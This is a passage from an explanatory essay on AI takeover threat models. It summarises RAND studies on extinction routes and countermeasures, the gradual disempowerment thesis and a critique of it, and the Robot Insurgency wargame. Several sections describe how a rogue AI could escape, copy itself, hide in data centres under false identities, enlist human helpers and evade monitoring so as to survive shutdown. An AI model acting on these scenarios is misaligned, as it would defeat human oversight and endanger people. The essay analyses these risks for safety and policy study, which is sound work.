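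They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and could not rule out extinction in every case.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world has too few warheads, and people live in too many places |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | A combination might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves |
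| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in enough quantity | An AI would have to keep large-scale production hidden from international monitoring |

Scattered survivors were the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave a large number alive:

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

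Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand people could be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. This would be like hunting down the last few guerrillas, except that the AI would not have to tell fighters from civilians.

According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to have extinction as an objective.
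2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because it would still have survivors to kill after society collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four. They also thought that someone could plausibly build one that did, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer does not think this justifies stopping AI development, because people value the benefits highly. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

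The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, and that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three dangers people already know about. One reader replied that the critics should have given an example of another method. That is a reasonable request, but the lack of an example is weak evidence that no other method exists, since a superintelligence might use one that people have failed to think of. The reader also pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

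The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone to take power. They defeat enough of the opposition to gain control, and can decide later what to do with the survivors. An AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked. It could also stop communities from isolating themselves, which would remove the main obstacle RAND found to extinction by disease.

RAND's study therefore supports those who doubt that an AI could suddenly exterminate humanity, but it offers little evidence on whether an AI could take control. If a few thousand people survived in remote valleys, humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors would have no way to threaten the AI or win back what everyone else had lost.

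### Seizing what it needs

An AI might want only computers, electricity and the factories that supply them. It could try to hold those and leave everyone else alone, as some conquerors have held ports without ruling the country behind them. Portugal held Goa from 1510 to 1961 without ever coming close to ruling India. The United States has held Guantánamo Bay in Cuba since 1903. Cuba's government has wanted it back since the 1959 revolution, but the Americans only need the Cubans to leave them alone.

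Capturing a capital has worked less reliably. A port is useful to whoever holds it, but a conqueror usually takes a capital to make the enemy surrender, and the enemy may refuse. Napoleon entered Moscow in September 1812, but the city was of little use to him unless the Tsar made peace. He waited five weeks for that, then began the retreat that destroyed his army. The Boers fought on for about two years after losing both of their capitals.

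Data centres and power stations are more like ports in this respect. An AI could use them even if no government ever recognised its right to them, but defending and supplying them would be difficult. When Cuba cut off the water to Guantánamo Bay in 1964, the US Navy brought in water by ship and built a desalination plant. An AI cut off in the same way would need replacement chips, transformers and cooling equipment, which come from suppliers all over the world. To get them, it would have to trade, make everything itself, or seize far more than a few buildings.

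Many countries today could also destroy a data centre with missiles from hundreds of miles away. Goa's Portuguese rulers were less exposed, because they could see an enemy fleet coming and for centuries few of their neighbours could match their ships. An AI that ignored the rest of humanity would leave those missiles with people who might use them, so it would need strong defences, a threat serious enough to deter an attack, or something to offer in exchange for peace.

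Such a peace might not last if the AI kept growing. The sheep farmers of Victoria needed more and more of the Gunditjmara's land, though they had no need to rule its people. An AI that began with a few power stations might later want the land, water and minerals around them, and people who had been safe because it ignored them would then be in its way.

### Gaining control without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI tried to seize power. People influence governments and companies by voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that neither can function without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent of GDP. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and the soldiers and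 police might refuse an order or let a rebellion succeed.

Suppose AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect the following:

1. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that do not, and less of the economy's income goes to workers.
2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.
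3. AI takes over much of the work of the army and police, so governments no longer need to worry as much about mutinies or revolts.
4. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil already depend little on their citizens' work. They can often ignore public opinion, because they collect little tax from ordinary people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But they still need people to serve in the army, and a state with AI soldiers might not.

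In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have less and less say over what the economy produces or how the government works. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford to live. Either outcome can happen without any AI aiming for it, as long as each company and government keeps making the choices that help it compete.

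Guerrillas can do nothing about a change like this. The FLN and the Viet Cong had foreign soldiers to shoot at and an obvious reason to start fighting, whereas people losing influence in this way might see only cheaper services and fewer job advertisements. A general strike would be powerful while companies still needed workers, but few people might want one until it was too late.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios portray people as much too passive. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios describe many ways in which the changes reinforce one another and almost none in which people push back. People who lose their jobs or their independence can organise, especially since many will be highly skilled professionals. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and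 farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI.

Jedlička expects a conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out because of it. The conflict might differ by country. The European Union may protect workers well enough to avoid the worst effects, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

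This makes a convincing case that people would resist, but a weaker one that they would succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and hanged some of them, and the factories kept their machines. The farm labourers did better, at least for a while, because many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might let governments predict unrest and stop it early. They also expect competition between states to push even cautious governments into using more AI.

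A different objection is that somebody would own the AI systems. If the systems reliably did what their owners wanted, most people would lose power to those owners rather than to the AI. Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money, or give everyone shares in them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that measures like these could keep people prosperous, but think people would still lose influence over where the economy was going. Much depends on whether laws would go on protecting people whose work nobody needed. British aristocrats lost most of their political power as industry grew, but many kept their estates, and the courts went on recognising their property, a protection the Gunditjmara did not have.

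### When the AI is the insurgent

Under all four aims, the AI is the side that wants to change things. But an AI that had escaped its developers and copied itself onto computers around the world might want only to survive. It would then be the insurgent, and humanity would be the strong actor trying to destroy a hidden enemy.

Having many copies would make the AI hard to eliminate. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, whether or not they find the others:

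chance of finding every copy = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one chance in 23,000. On average they would miss ten copies, and any of the ten could start spreading again. In practice, defenders who found one copy might learn how to recognise the rest, which would greatly improve their chances. But if all the copies used a disguise that nobody had seen through, the defenders might miss most of them.

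The defenders would not have to find every copy at once, however. They could wear the AI down by finding copies faster than it made new ones. The number of copies grows only if

new copies that each copy makes per month × months before defenders find it > 1

If each copy of the AI makes one new copy every two months and lasts six weeks, it makes an average of 0.75 new copies in its lifetime (0.5 per month × 1.5 months), and the AI slowly disappears. If each copy lasts three months, it makes an average of 1.5, and the AI spreads. The same defenders could therefore win or lose depending on how quickly they noticed something wrong.

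Ordinary computing would give an AI a good place to hide. Large data centres run programs for huge numbers of customers and do not look closely at most of them, so an AI with a false company name and a working bank account might pass for one of them. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. This is some evidence that an AI could get in, though staying hidden during a determined search would be much harder.

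Human sympathisers could rent computers and open accounts for the AI, or warn it about searches. Some might help for money and others out of affection. People whose jobs depended on AI might also oppose drastic measures against it, without meaning to help this particular AI.

The AI would also have serious supply problems. A simple computer virus can run on almost any computer. Conficker, a program that began spreading in 2008, infected millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands still had it a decade later. The most capable AI models are far larger. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. To run at a useful speed, it would need a group of specialised chips with enough memory to hold most of that, which an office computer doesn't have.

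Such chips are expensive to rent. Suppose a suitable server costs $20 an hour:

$20 × 24 × 365 ≈ $175,000 a year

A thousand servers would cost $175 million a year. An AI could try to earn or steal the money, or take over servers without paying. But customers complain about missing money, and owners notice when their chips are busy. The power the chips use also appears on an electricity bill.

A copy of an AI stored on a disk would need no money and almost no attention. It might last for decades, but it could not do anything until someone ran it. An AI could stay safe only by doing very little, because achieving something would require using more chips and taking more risks. Part-time guerrillas faced the same tradeoff, but they could grow their own food while they waited.

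It is also unclear whether survival would count as winning. The Taliban could win by surviving because the Americans eventually went home. People cannot leave the Earth to the AI, so they would have a much stronger reason to keep searching. They might get tired of searching and learn to live with a few hidden copies, as they live with computer viruses and organised crime, but that would be a stalemate, far short of an AI takeover. To win, the insurgents in Vietnam and Afghanistan also had to do more than survive. North Vietnam needed an army with tanks, and the Taliban needed the Afghan army to stop fighting.

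Waiting might not help the AI either. While it hid on borrowed machines, companies would keep building better models with far more computing power, and some of those models could help look for it. An AI from 2026 that was still hiding in 2030 might be badly out of date, unless it had managed to improve itself using the chips it could get.

### What could people do about it?

RAND has studied how the American government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was responsible. A week later, they learned that AI agents were spreading through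 computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

The players first struggled to identify the attacker. If China had carried out the attack, they thought the United States should prepare for a war over Taiwan, but if an AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to stop the AI from spreading. They could not do both, so an AI could gain time if its enemies blamed one another, even if it had not planned for them to do so.

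Even after learning who was responsible, the players were unsure how to attack the agents. They doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale, and did not know which ones to target. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. The exercise is useful evidence of how prepared these officials felt, but not of how likely such a crisis is, because its designers had already decided that the agents would escape and spread.

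In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks at what the United States could do alone and at short notice in the worst case. Vermeer assumes the AI has spread around the world, threatens people on a huge scale and can survive without human maintenance. No AI today can survive without human maintenance, so people would have a better chance now than in this scenario.

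The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer calculates that it might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Nobody knows how much damage this would do to computers inside buildings, and large data centres may be among the better protected. Power grids are more vulnerable, so people could lose electricity and communications while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might think the United States was attacking them and fire back.

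Shutting down the internet would stop the AI's copies from coordinating, if it worked. But nobody can turn off the whole internet from one place, because engineers designed it with many alternative routes, and different companies and countries control different parts of it. The United States might be able to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers. But this would hinder people much more than an AI, which could use the numbers instead. A shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces. The copies would still exist, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

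The remaining option is to send other programs after the AI. Some could copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin". Others could find its copies and delete them. These hunters might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too. But they could openly use whole data centres, while the AI would have to use whatever chips it could find, and Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits people placed on them. He considers such programs more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative.

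Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important. His study deliberately leaves out deterring the AI, bargaining with it, and smaller measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion in space. Cutting it would probably require help from several governments and companies, and they would find it much easier to act quickly if they had agreed beforehand who would switch off what, and how to reach one another if the internet was down.
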